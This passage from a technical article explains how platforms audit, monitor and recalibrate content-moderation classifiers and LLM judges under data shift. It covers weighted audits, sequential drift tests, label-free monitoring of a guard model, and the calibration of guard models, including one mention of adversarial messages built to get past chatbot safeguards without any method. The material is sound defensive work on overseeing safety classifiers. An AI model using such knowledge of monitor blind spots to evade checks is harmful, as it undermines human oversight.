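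The remedy is to audit a random sample of the posts that reviewers would not otherwise check. Suppose that, out of 10,000 posts, reviewers check all 1,000 in the review band and a random 1% of the other 9,000. They find that the filter misclassified 200 posts in the band and 3 of the 90 audited posts. Each audited post represents 100 posts, so the three errors suggest about 300 errors outside the band.

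In general, let eᵢ be 1 if the filter was wrong about post i and 0 otherwise, and let aᵢ be the probability that post i gets a label. Then

estimated errors = Σ eᵢ/aᵢ, summed over the labelled posts

This method, inverse-probability weighting, gives 200/1 + 3/0.01 = 500 errors here, or 5% of all posts. Pooling the labels without weights would give 203/1,090, or 19%, and would hide that most of the errors are in decisions nobody reviewed.

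The formula works because a misjudged post with a 1% chance of an audit adds 100 to the sum one time in a hundred, or 1 on average. The formula requires no assumptions about the filter. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses a model's confidence to divide cases into groups, then samples at random within each group. The estimate is valid even if the confidence is miscalibrated, because confidence only defines the groups. The same weights can be used to check calibration. Within any range of scores, the estimated share of harmful posts is Σ Yᵢ/aᵢ divided by Σ 1/aᵢ.

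An estimate based on three errors is rough. Its standard error is

9,000 × √(0.033 × 0.967/90) ≈ 170

and an exact 95% interval runs from about 60 to 850 errors. Even if the audit had found no errors at all, the platform could rule out only totals above about 300 with 95% confidence.

A platform can learn more from the same number of labels by giving some posts a higher chance of being audited. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes sampling posts according to how many people saw them and how high a classifier scored them. A floor keeps every post's selection probability above zero, because no weight can make up for posts that the audit could never select. But if the floor is very low, a single post can change the estimate a lot. A harmful post that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection adds 10,000 to the estimated number of harmful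 posts when it is selected.

### How many labels does a check need?

Suppose the filter gives posts a score of p₀, but the true share of harmful posts at that score is p₁. The number of labelled posts needed to detect the difference is approximately

n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a claimed share of 0.90 and a true share of 0.80, the bracket is (0.588 + 0.336)/0.10 = 9.24, and its square is 85.4, so the check requires 86 posts. If the true share is 0.85, it requires 316. Distinguishing a true share of 0.02 from a claimed 0.01 requires about 980, even though the filter would be missing twice as many harmful posts as it should.

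A uniform audit labels few posts at a given score if that score is rare. If 50 posts a day score about 0.90, a 1% audit labels one of them every two days and needs almost six months to collect 86 labels. Auditing a fifth of the posts at that score would collect as many in nine days. If 9,000 posts a day score 0.01, a 1% audit collects 980 labels at that score in 11 days.

### Why repeated checks need sequential tests

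The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. If the platform tests a new batch of labels every day, a perfectly calibrated filter has a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of at least one false alarm within 30 days and is almost certain to have one within a year.

A sequential test allows for repeated looks. One kind works like a series of fair bets against the filter. The platform starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that posts scored 0.90 are really harmful only 80% of the time. After each labelled post, it multiplies the stake by the probability of the outcome under the bet, divided by its probability under the filter's score:

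- 0.80/0.90 = 0.89 if the post is harmful
- 0.20/0.10 = 2 if the post is harmless

If the filter is right, the average multiplier is 0.90 × 0.89 + 0.10 × 2 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. The platform can therefore check the stake after every post and raise an alarm at 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the true share is 0.80, the stake reaches 20 after a little over 70 posts on average, though the number varies widely.

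The multipliers are called e-values, and *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) builds tests of this kind. These tests can miss small changes. In a robot example in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026), such a monitor raised an alarm in 9 of the 20 runs with the largest drift and in none of the 20 runs with the smallest.

A long calibrated period also makes the simple version slow. The stake shrinks while the filter is right, and after 300 posts it is typically near 0.00002, so a later change has a lot of ground to make up. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, solves this by never letting the stake fall below 1. In logarithms, with W for the log of the latest multiplier, the running total is

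S = max(0, previous S + W)

A CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes, so its designer controls how often this happens. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) simulate outcomes from a calibrated model to set the alarm level. With a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 200 cases, their test took 37 or 38 cases on average to detect that the true odds were double or half the stated odds.

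Franck and colleagues also tried the test on a network that distinguishes vehicles from animals. Neither the network's training data nor its recalibration data included birds or planes. The test raised no alarm during 3,500 familiar images. Then half the images began to show birds or planes, and it raised an alarm on the 33rd of these new images. Franck and colleagues expect slower alarms when new types arrive gradually. The result also depended on which error the test was designed to detect. Tests for overconfidence and for scores that were too low raised an alarm, while tests for underconfidence and for scores that were too high did not. Platform operators who don't know which error to expect should therefore run several tests.

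Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, tests whether the relation between forecasts and outcomes has changed, without choosing a direction. In simulations with numerical forecasts, the method gave false alarms in 3.8% of runs and detected a sudden, general change after 77 cases on average. It took 1,919 cases when the change began in one region of the inputs and spread. An older detector, ADWIN, was faster in both situations and had fewer false alarms, but it has no guarantee for unlimited monitoring. Farran's method can also raise an alarm when calibration improves.

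An alarm is more useful if it indicates what to repair. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, monitored models that predict which homeowners will repay their mortgages early. Early repayments rise everywhere when interest rates fall, but the models may still tell borrowers apart as well as before. Xu therefore uses one test for the number of early repayments and another for which loans are repaid early, given that number. The first corresponds to the offset b in Platt scaling and the second to the slope a. On data from 2016 to 2025, the test of the number raised an alarm in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one frozen in 2015. The main slope test raised no alarm for either model, although a separate test for changes in the slope detected a fall for the frozen model in April 2018.

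### Monitoring a safety classifier without labels

Sequential tests can also use signals that don't require labels. Sandoval and Topcu tested this in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (August 2026) on Llama-Guard-3, a classifier that labels exchanges with a chatbot as safe or unsafe. They trained two small models, one for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe" ones, that use the classifier's internal state to estimate the probability that its verdict follows a written policy.

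For each kind of verdict, the monitor counts how often this probability falls below 0.5 and how often below 0.95. A CUSUM test on each of the four counters raises an alarm if low values become more common than they were on clean traffic. Once the two models have been trained on labeled data, monitoring requires no labels.

Each test stream began with 2,000 clean exchanges. Over the next 19,000, the share of exchanges from a new category of harm, such as fraud or disinformation, rose steadily from 0 to 30%. There were 100 streams, ten random versions for each of ten categories. The monitor raised an alarm in all of them, at a median share of 11.5%. A stream reaches that share about 7,300 exchanges after the rise begins, and roughly 420 of those exchanges are from the new category.

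The monitor raised a false alarm in 14 of 90 streams of clean traffic (16%), within the 30% that Sandoval and Topcu had allowed for. The 90 streams were random versions of the same traffic, so they are weaker evidence than 90 independent samples.

A simpler monitor did almost as well. It applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to the classifier's own scores, detected all 100 changes at a median share of 13.4%, and gave no false alarms on the 90 clean streams. It may be the better choice for a platform that needs only an alarm, especially as it does not need access to the classifier's internal state. A third monitor, which counted low-confidence verdicts, raised an alarm on every clean stream. Such verdicts made up 6.1% of the total on the data used to set it up and 7.3% on other clean traffic, and its alarm level did not allow for this ordinary variation.

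The changes were simulated, and real ones may be less regular. The monitor also missed some changes when several occurred in sequence. Sandoval and Topcu ran five sequences, updating the monitor after each repair so that the earlier categories became part of its normal traffic. In two of the sequences, the last new category raised no alarm. Only an alarm triggered labelling, so nobody could tell whether the exchanges in those categories were doing harm. A random audit would have supplied the missing labels.

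### Re-running a fixed audit set

Sometimes the classifier changes instead of the posts. The supplier of a language-model judge may replace the model, or the platform may reword the prompt. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) found that such choices could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points in tests on business texts.

The platform can keep a fixed set of labelled posts and run it through every new version. Because both versions classify the same posts, only the posts on which they differ matter. Suppose the set has 500 posts, and the old version makes 30 errors and the new one 44. If these counts came from two separate samples of 500 posts, chance could easily explain the difference. But if both versions are wrong on the same 22 posts, the old one alone is wrong on 8 and the new one alone on 22 others. If the versions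 were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would occur only 1.6% of the time.

Running the filter on the set regularly can also reveal changes that a supplier has not announced. But this cannot detect changes in the posts, because the set contains no new posts. An unchanged filter will get the same result every month even as users adopt slang that it misses. The labels also reflect the policy at the time reviewers wrote them, so the platform has to relabel the set when the policy changes. A fresh random audit covers all these changes but does not show which of them occurred, so the two checks complement each other.

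### When reviewers disagree

Every check that uses labels depends on the reviewers being right. In an audit of confident decisions, the reviewers' mistakes can outnumber the filter's. Suppose the filter cleared all 90 audited posts and all of them are harmless. A reviewer who wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts will report four or five errors on average, more than the three in the earlier example. The platform can ask a second reviewer to check every reported error. If the second reviewer has the same error rate and the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, both will wrongly flag only 1 harmless post in 400. The second review won't catch harmful posts that both the filter and the first reviewer missed.

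Experts can disagree about a label without any of them being mistaken. Suppose 60 of 100 experts call a post harmful and 40 call it harmless. The true probability that it is harmful depends on what "harmful" means. If the platform defines it as the majority's verdict, the post is harmful, and a filter that could predict the split should give it a probability of 1. If it means that a randomly chosen expert would call the post harmful, the probability is 0.60. A biopsy, however, can settle whether a lump is malignant, so a 60/40 split among radiologists is only evidence. The probability of malignancy is then the share of lumps with such a split that prove to be malignant, which could be well above or below 0.60.

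Recalibration depends on whether the labels come from a majority vote or from individual experts. Suppose the calibration data contain 100 posts, each of which 60% of experts consider harmful. Majority voting labels all 100 harmful, which pushes their predicted probabilities towards 1. If one randomly chosen expert labels each post, about 60 are labelled harmful, which pulls the probabilities towards 0.60. A platform that wants its scores to reflect the split among experts can therefore use individual answers, without collecting many reviews of every post.

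*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, July 2026) measured how far two calibration targets, ordinary single labels and the full distribution of human answers, can diverge. The first of its three collections had about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. The other two had 100 judgments for each pair of sentences on whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Dogah tested three models on each collection. For every model, Dogah fitted a separate temperature to each target, then compared the resulting predictions with the human answers on held-out cases.

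The temperature fitted to single labels gave a worse Brier score in all nine combinations, by an average of 0.003 for images and 0.079 for sentences (with squared errors summed over all classes). Matching the human answers required a temperature about 1.3 times as high for images and 2.2 to 3.5 times as high for sentences. The pattern was the same with isotonic regression.

The direction of the difference is unsurprising, since the second temperature was fitted to the same kind of target that the test used. It was also fitted to cases from the same collection as the test cases, while the first was fitted to separate validation data, so part of the gap may come from differences between the cases. The exact figures may not carry over to current models or to content moderation, because the sentence pairs were chosen for their ambiguity and the models were small and old, with only 50% to 53%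 accuracy on one sentence collection. But people also reasonably disagree about moderation decisions, so a filter that looks calibrated against majority labels may be badly overconfident about the next reviewer's judgment.

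## Can calibration be restored on changed data?

A platform can restore calibration after a shift if it knows what kind of change occurred or has fresh labels. Without either, no method can guarantee it.

### Why unlabelled posts are not enough

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove this with two hypothetical cases. In both, the platform has the same old labelled posts, and all the new posts have the same content. In the first case 25% of the new posts are harmful, and in the second 75% are. The platform observes the same data in both cases, so any method must give the same probability in both. An answer of 0.25 would be right in the first case but wrong by 0.50 in the second. An answer of 0.50 has the smallest worst-case error, because it is wrong by 0.25 in both.

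Even knowing the new base rate would not be enough. Suppose half the new posts score 0.25 and half score 0.75. These scores could be correct, or they could be reversed, with 75% of the low-scoring posts and 25% of the high-scoring posts being harmful. The base rate is 0.50 in both cases, but the average calibration error is 0 in the first and 0.50 in the second.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result for accuracy. Even someone who knows everything about the old data and the new inputs can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if an assumption about the shift fixes the new probability of each label for each input. Covariate shift and prior shift are both such assumptions, but they give different accuracies for the same data.

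These proofs concern the worst case, and a rough assumption can work well in practice. Garg and colleagues' own method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases below it equals the error rate on those cases. If the filter misjudged 8% of old posts, and 8% of all old posts had a confidence below 0.70, the threshold is 0.70. If 15% of new posts then fall below 0.70, the method predicts an error rate of 15%. On a range of image and text collections, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But it would count a threat in new slang as correctly classified if the filter confidently cleared it, and it gives only an overall error rate, not a probability for each post.

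### Estimating a new base rate

Under prior shift, correcting the scores requires only the new base rate. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), estimate it from unlabelled cases with a procedure called expectation-maximisation (EM):

1. Take the old base rate as the first estimate.
2. Multiply every new post's odds of harm by k, the ratio of the estimated base-rate odds to the old ones.
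3. Average the corrected probabilities. This average is the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose 20% of old posts were harmful, and a calibrated filter gave 0.80 to a fifth of all posts and 0.05 to the rest. Now 35% of posts score 0.80. The first three rounds are:

| Estimated base rate | k | 0.80 becomes | 0.05 becomes | Average over new posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
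| 0.200 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.313 |
| 0.313 | 1.82 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.364 |
| 0.364 | 2.29 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.386 |

The estimated base rate settles at 0.40, the value that makes the new scores most likely. At that rate, the two scores become 0.91 and 0.12. Averaging the raw scores would have given 0.313, because they still reflect the old base rate.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, analyse a method that uses only the filter's yes-or-no decisions. At a threshold of 0.50, this filter flags 80% of harmful posts and 5% of harmless ones. If the new base rate is π′, the share of posts flagged is

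0.80π′ + 0.05(1 − π′)

The filter now flags 35% of posts, so π′ = (0.35 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.40. With more than two classes, the calculation becomes a set of linear equations whose coefficients come from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each label to items in each class.

This method does not require calibrated scores, but the classifier has to tell the classes apart. If it flagged 30% of harmful posts and 20% of harmless ones, an error of 0.01 in the share flagged would change the estimated base rate by 0.10. If the two rates were equal, the equation would have no unique solution.

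Saerens and colleagues compared EM with the confusion matrix method on artificial data, using a neural network trained on equal numbers of examples from each class. When the true base rate was 10%, the EM estimate was 14.7% and the confusion matrix estimate was 18.1%. Correcting the network's outputs with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true base rate. The confusion matrix estimate may have been less accurate because they measured the matrix on training data, where networks usually make fewer mistakes.

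EM is more sensitive to miscalibration. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, found that it outperformed confusion-matrix methods on images of digits, objects and eyes if they first recalibrated the classifier with an offset for each class. For a yes-or-no filter, this recalibration is Platt scaling. Temperature scaling alone often left the average probability different from the base rate. If a filter's average score is 0.25 on old posts of which 20% are harmful, EM with 20% as the old base rate would estimate a rise in harmful posts even if nothing had changed. Alexandari and colleagues therefore use the average recalibrated score as the old base rate, not the share of positive labels. They also prove that EM converges to the best-fitting base rate, which Saerens and colleagues had not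 been sure of.

A platform with an ensemble should recalibrate the average before applying EM, even if every member is already calibrated.

Both methods fail if harmful or harmless posts start to look different than they did before. Suppose the base rate stays at 20%, but a new kind of joke raises the share of harmless posts that the filter flags from 5% to 15%. The filter now flags 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 28% of posts. Both methods treat the increase as a rise in harmful posts and estimate a base rate of 31%. The correction then raises a score of 0.80 to 0.88, although the true share of harmful posts among those that originally score 0.80 has fallen to 0.57.

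Afrin and Shihab tested EM on language-model judges. Eight judges each estimated the probability that an answer was correct on eight tasks, including mathematics, coding and summarising. The researchers fitted Platt scaling on one task and applied it to another, for all 448 combinations of a judge and two tasks. On average, this lowered the Brier score by 0.052 compared with the raw scores, but adding EM raised it to 0.023 above that of the raw scores. EM had only 16 unlabelled scores from each new task, which made its estimates noisy. But EM helped when the researchers simulated a pure prior shift, so the main problem was probably that correct and incorrect answers look different from task to task.

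### Weighting old posts to match new ones

Under covariate shift, the old labels are still right, but the mix of posts is wrong. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, correct the mix by weighting each old post when they fit the recalibration map. They choose the map g that minimises

Σ w(x) × loss(g(score), label), summed over the old labelled posts

w(x) is again the density ratio of the new mix to the old, so if the weights are exact, the weighted loss on old posts matches the expected loss on new ones. The method works with any recalibration map fitted by minimising a loss, including temperature scaling and isotonic regression.

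The weights usually come from a second classifier, trained to distinguish new posts from old ones. If it gives a post a probability c of being new, the estimated weight is

w(x) = (number of old posts ÷ number of new posts) × c/(1 − c)

With equal numbers of old and new posts, c = 0.50 gives a weight of 1 and c = 0.90 gives a weight of 9. Computing these weights requires no labels for the new posts.

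In one test, Pampari and Ermon trained a network on one collection of handwritten digits and adapted it to another, where it classified 70% of the digits correctly. Ordinary temperature scaling on the first collection left the network poorly calibrated on the second, while the weighted version calibrated it almost as well as a temperature fitted with labels from the second.

Large weights make the fit unstable. Suppose 100 old labelled posts share a score of 0.70, of which 98 are news comments and 2 are chat messages. In the new mix, half the posts at this score are chat. Each chat message then has a weight of 25 and each news comment about 0.5, so the two chat messages count as much as the other 98 posts combined. If 90% of the news comments and half of all chat messages are harmful, the right probability is 0.70. But the estimate depends on two labels:

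| Harmful among the two chat messages | Chance of this | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.95 |

The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of this problem. Here it is about 8, so the 100 labels give about as much information as 8 equally weighted ones.

Errors in the weights add to the problem. If the second classifier gives a chat message 0.95 when the right value is 0.90, the message's weight more than doubles, from 9 to 19. Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, prove an upper bound on the squared error of the weights that grows with the fourth power of M + 1, where M is the largest possible weight. Capping the weights makes the fit steadier but stops the weighted old posts from fully matching the new mix.

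A few heavily weighted posts are less likely to distort a calibration map that has few parameters. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) therefore uses temperature scaling, which has only one. It also fits a separate temperature to the second classifier so that the weights come from calibrated probabilities. The method still assumes that the weights have an upper limit.

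Weighting cannot help if the old data contain nothing like the new data. In Afrin and Shihab's transfers between tasks, the second classifier could usually separate old questions from new ones perfectly. The capped weights were then nearly equal, apparently because all the old questions looked equally unlike the new ones. Weighted and unweighted Platt scaling gave the same average Brier score, 0.362. The median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, so a high effective sample size does not show that weighting has worked. In a simulation where old and new cases overlapped, weighting reduced the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about the same score as the true weights gave.

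### Adjusting confidence case by case

The methods so far fit one map for all new posts. Another approach gives each post, or each kind of post, its own temperature. Roschewitz and colleagues describe three such methods:

| Method | What sets the temperature | What the developer needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Density-aware calibration | The distance from a case to its nearest known neighbours in the network's internal representations | Labelled calibration data and stored representations of familiar cases |
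| Energy-based calibration | The overall size of the logits | Labelled calibration data and a set of unrelated cases |
| Temperatures learned from several domains | A model that predicts a temperature from the kind of data | Labelled data from several domains that resemble future shifts |

Density-aware calibration can lower the confidence of a post that lies far from every familiar one, even if the network is certain about it. Energy-based calibration uses information that the probabilities leave out. The energy of a case is

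−ln(Σ exp(zⱼ))

where zⱼ is the logit for class j. A network with one logit for "harmful" and one for "harmless" gives the same probability, 0.998, to a post with logits of 6 and 0 as to one with logits of 1 and −5. But their energies are −6 and −1. If familiar posts usually have large logits, the second post deserves less confidence.

None of these methods needs data from the new population, so a platform can use them before a shift occurs. However, they work only if the shift affects the signals they rely on. A change in policy, for example, alters neither a post's distance from its neighbours nor its logits. Roschewitz and colleagues consider learning from several domains highly impractical, because the developer needs domains that already capture future shifts.

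In tests, density-aware calibration clearly helped on mammograms, had little effect on several other tasks, and worsened some methods' calibration on tissue slides. Energy-based calibration, which uses unrelated images, did well, but so did ordinary temperature scaling when given the same images. The benefit therefore seems to come more from those images than from the energy.

The researchers also tested energy-based calibration on their ensembles. As with temperature scaling, applying it before averaging worked better on shifted data.

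### Refitting on a small number of fresh labels

Fresh labels remove the need to guess what has changed, but a small sample can support only a simple map. As an approximation, fitting a map on n labelled posts adds

number of fitted values × average of p(1 − p) ÷ n

to the expected Brier score, compared with the best map of the same form. Suppose the true frequencies are near 0.20 or 0.80, so that p(1 − p) is 0.16. With 100 labels, each fitted value adds 0.0016. Temperature scaling adds 0.0016, Platt scaling adds 0.003, and a free-form map with a separate frequency for each of ten bins adds 0.016.

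The free-form map is worth this extra error only if Platt scaling fits badly. The difference of 0.013 corresponds to a typical gap of 0.11 between the best Platt curve and the true frequencies. With 1,000 labels, a gap of 0.04 would be enough. Isotonic regression usually falls between the two methods because it merges neighbouring cases into fewer steps.

Which single parameter to fit also depends on what has changed. If only the base rate has moved, the platform should fit the offset b. If the filter has become overconfident in both directions, a temperature is the better choice. Platt scaling handles both changes but requires fitting one more parameter. When harm is rare, 100 random posts may include only five harmful ones, so the platform should label more of the high-scoring posts and give them less weight in the fit to correct for the oversampling.

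Afrin and Shihab's experiment shows how useful even 16 labels can be. They tested each map on 24 other answers from the new task:

| Map | Labels used for fitting | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 24 from one other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | 24 from one other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | 24 from one other task | −0.078 | 33% |
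| Temperature | All seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

Calibrating on 16 labels from the target task worked slightly better than calibrating on many more from seven other tasks, and the simplest calibration map worked best. But the judges' raw Brier score averaged 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 0.50. The best method reduced it to 0.243, only slightly better than 0.25, so most of the benefit may have come from pulling extreme scores towards the middle.

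Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger judge, is a better test because its raw Brier score was 0.232. Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened the score to 0.284. Fitting it on 16 labels from the new task instead improved the score to 0.180 and made none of the 56 transfers worse. These experiments used single judges, so they do not show how a panel would respond.

The same study suggests using scarce labels to repair calibration before trying to prove that the old map has failed. Afrin and Shihab derived a test that rejects a map only if its error must exceed a set tolerance. In simulations with 1,024 labels from each task, the test detected only 13% of the maps that had failed.

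### Recalibrating continuously

If labels arrive steadily, for instance from a daily random audit, the platform can keep adjusting its map. The simplest way is to refit it regularly on the latest few hundred labels. Online recalibration instead makes a small correction after every label. For an offset b added to the filter's log-odds, the update is

new b = old b + η(Y − p)

where p is the recalibrated probability and η is a small step size. With η = 0.1, a harmless post at 0.80 lowers b by 0.08, and the next post with the same raw score gets 0.79. A harmful post at 0.80 raises b by 0.02. The two effects balance when 80% of such posts are harmful.

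Adding up the updates over T labelled posts gives a guarantee:

average of (Y − p) = (final b − initial b) ÷ (ηT)

In an earlier example, the base rate fell from 10% to 1% and the right offset was −2.40. If b moves from 0 to −2.40 over 1,000 labelled posts, the average probability over those posts is too high by 2.40/100 = 0.024. As long as b stays within a fixed range, this average error shrinks towards zero as labels accumulate, however the data change.

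The guarantee covers only the overall average. The filter's probabilities can still be too high at some scores and too low at others, although updating the slope of Platt scaling in the same way can reduce these errors. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved a stronger guarantee in 1998. A forecaster who chooses probabilities partly at random can be calibrated at every score in the long run, on any sequence of outcomes, but calibration alone does not make the forecasts useful.

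A large step size η lets the method follow a sudden change quickly but makes the probabilities jump after each surprising label, while a small one is steadier but slower. The method needs only a single score, so it works equally well on an ensemble's average or a recalibrated vote share.

### Controlling the error rate without probabilities

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a probability. For a post, the set can be "harmful", "harmless", both or neither. The platform uses calibration data to choose how much support a label needs to be included, so that the set misses the true label for, say, 10% of posts. This works if new posts come from the same population as the calibration data.

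Adaptive conformal prediction, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, drops that condition. It replaces the fixed 10% with a setting a, which it changes after each labelled post:

new a = old a + γ(0.10 − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the set left out the true label and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.02, a miss lowers a by 0.018, which makes later sets larger, and a correct set raises a by 0.002. If a falls to 0 or below, every set includes both labels and cannot miss, so a rises again. If a rises above 1, every set is empty and must miss, so a falls again. This keeps a between about 0 and 1, and adding up the updates as before then limits the total error. After 1,000 labelled posts, the miss rate must be between 5.5% and 10.6%, however the data have changed.

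This guarantee doesn't make the filter's probabilities correct. A rule that ignored the content and gave both labels to nine posts out of ten and an empty set to the tenth would also miss exactly 10% of the time. The guarantee covers only posts that receive labels, and it is an average over time, so the miss rate can be much higher just after a change or for posts in one dialect. The method suits a platform that wants to send every post with both labels to a reviewer, but Chow's rule and the cost-optimal threshold still require probabilities.

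### Multicalibration algorithms

Multicalibration algorithms can correct errors that differ between groups, which no map on the score alone can do. A basic version works as follows:

1. Find a group and a range of scores where the average score differs from the share of harmful posts by more than a set tolerance.
2. Shift the scores of those posts by the difference.
3. Repeat until no such group and range remain.

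The procedure has to end because each correction lowers the Brier score on the calibration data by the share of posts affected times the squared gap. If every correction affects at least 5% of posts and closes a gap of at least 0.20, it lowers the Brier score by at least 0.002. A filter that starts with a Brier score of 0.17 therefore needs at most 85 corrections.

Tax and colleagues built a method for Meta that uses decision trees to find such regions. On 11 public datasets, the method reduced the error in the worst-calibrated group by an average of 56%, compared with 10% for isotonic regression. In production, it makes more than a million predictions per second. All 27 models in its live tests were ensembles of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the earlier ones, so the tests provide only indirect evidence about ensembles that average or vote.

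*On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the calibration error that this method leaves in the training data. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of boosting rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. More rounds can also overfit, and the paper's experiments confirm that the developer has to stop when results on held-out data get worse.

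Held-out data from before a shift cannot be used to detect harm that appears afterwards. Tax and colleagues warn that their method may worsen predictions under concept shift. In a second round of tests on 65 production models, it improved ECE for 86% of them, but for the worst tenth it raised ECE by at least 26%. They examined a sample of the models that got worse and traced most cases to mistakes in setting up the data, such as training and test sets from clearly different populations.

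After such a change, the platform can rerun the algorithm on fresh labels, but this requires many more labels than a simple refit. Under Tax and colleagues' default settings, each group that a tree separates must contain at least 160 cases, so the trees could not divide the posts with only 100 labels.

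## How well calibrated are language models that classify and judge text?

Language models that classify text are often badly calibrated, and most of the errors found so far are overconfidence. They output text instead of a score, so a platform first has to choose how to get a probability from them.

### Ways to get a probability

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a logit for every token it could write next. Suppose a prompt asks whether a post is "safe" or "unsafe", and z stands for the logits of those two tokens. The token weight of "unsafe" is

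exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60, "safe" 0.15 and all other tokens a combined 0.25, the token weight for "unsafe" is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. This is the model's probability that the next token is "unsafe", given that it is one of those two words, and it may differ from the share of posts with that weight that are harmful.

A stated confidence is a number that the model writes on request, such as 8 out of 10. It is available even if the supplier hides the logits. But the number has only a few possible values, and because it is also generated text, it may not reflect how close the model was to giving the other verdict.

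The platform can also run the same prompt several times with random sampling and use the share of runs that say "unsafe", which measures how consistently the model reaches that verdict. If the verdict is the first token and the sampling follows the model's own probabilities, the share approaches the probability of the "unsafe" token with more runs, so repetition is only a slow way to estimate that probability. If the model reasons before it answers, its reasoning can differ between runs, and the share averages over those differences.

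*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared these signals on six general-purpose models, using about 1,400 items, about half of them harmful, from seven safety collections. The last three columns below show how well each signal picks out a model's mistakes. As in the thyroid study, they give the error rate among the items not sent to reviewers, averaged over every possible number of referrals.

| Model | ECE, token weight | ECE, stated confidence | Error rate, token weight | Error rate, stated confidence | Error rate, five runs |
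|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.097 | 0.163 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 0.086 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.190 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 0.166 | 0.137 | 0.152 | 0.232 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 0.040 | 0.246 | 0.305 | 0.304 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.189 | 0.300 | 0.329 | 0.427 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated for every model, but token weight was better at identifying errors. Token weight is therefore the better choice for a platform with labelled posts, because recalibration on those posts can correct poorly calibrated values but cannot improve a poor ranking. Agreement over five runs was worst at identifying errors for five of the six models. One likely reason is that five runs allow only three levels of agreement (three, four or five matching verdicts), which leaves many ties.

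A model with a low ECE could still be a poor moderator. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE for stated confidence and nearly the lowest for token weight, but it missed 54% of the harmful items.

The letters assigned to the answers also affect the errors. Hu's models answered (A) to flag an item and (B) to leave it. With these labels, OLMo-2-7B missed 80% of the immoral actions in one collection and wrongly flagged 3% of the acceptable ones. When Hu swapped the letters, it missed 2% and wrongly flagged 73%, so the token weight partly reflected a preference for a letter. The swap changed whether misses or wrong flags predominated in 4 of 12 combinations of model and collection, while rewording the policy did so in only one.

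### Guard models

Guard models are language models trained to check users' messages to a chatbot, the chatbot's replies, or both. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on 12 datasets, using the token weight as the probability. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are a baseline, not a description of current systems.

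Of the guards tested, WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on users' messages, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on replies, at 11.4%. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with a confidence above 90%. Calibration also varied greatly between collections, with WildGuard's ECE on users' messages ranging from 4.4% to 33.8%.

Liu and colleagues also used adversarial messages, written by people or programs to get past a chatbot's safeguards. On these, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. Because confidence cannot exceed 100%, overconfidence can add no more to the ECE than the error rate, and an F1 of 92.8% allows an error rate of at most 13.4%. If both figures describe the same verdicts, at least 21.5 points of the ECE must come from underconfidence, meaning verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. Raising the temperature would make that part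 worse.

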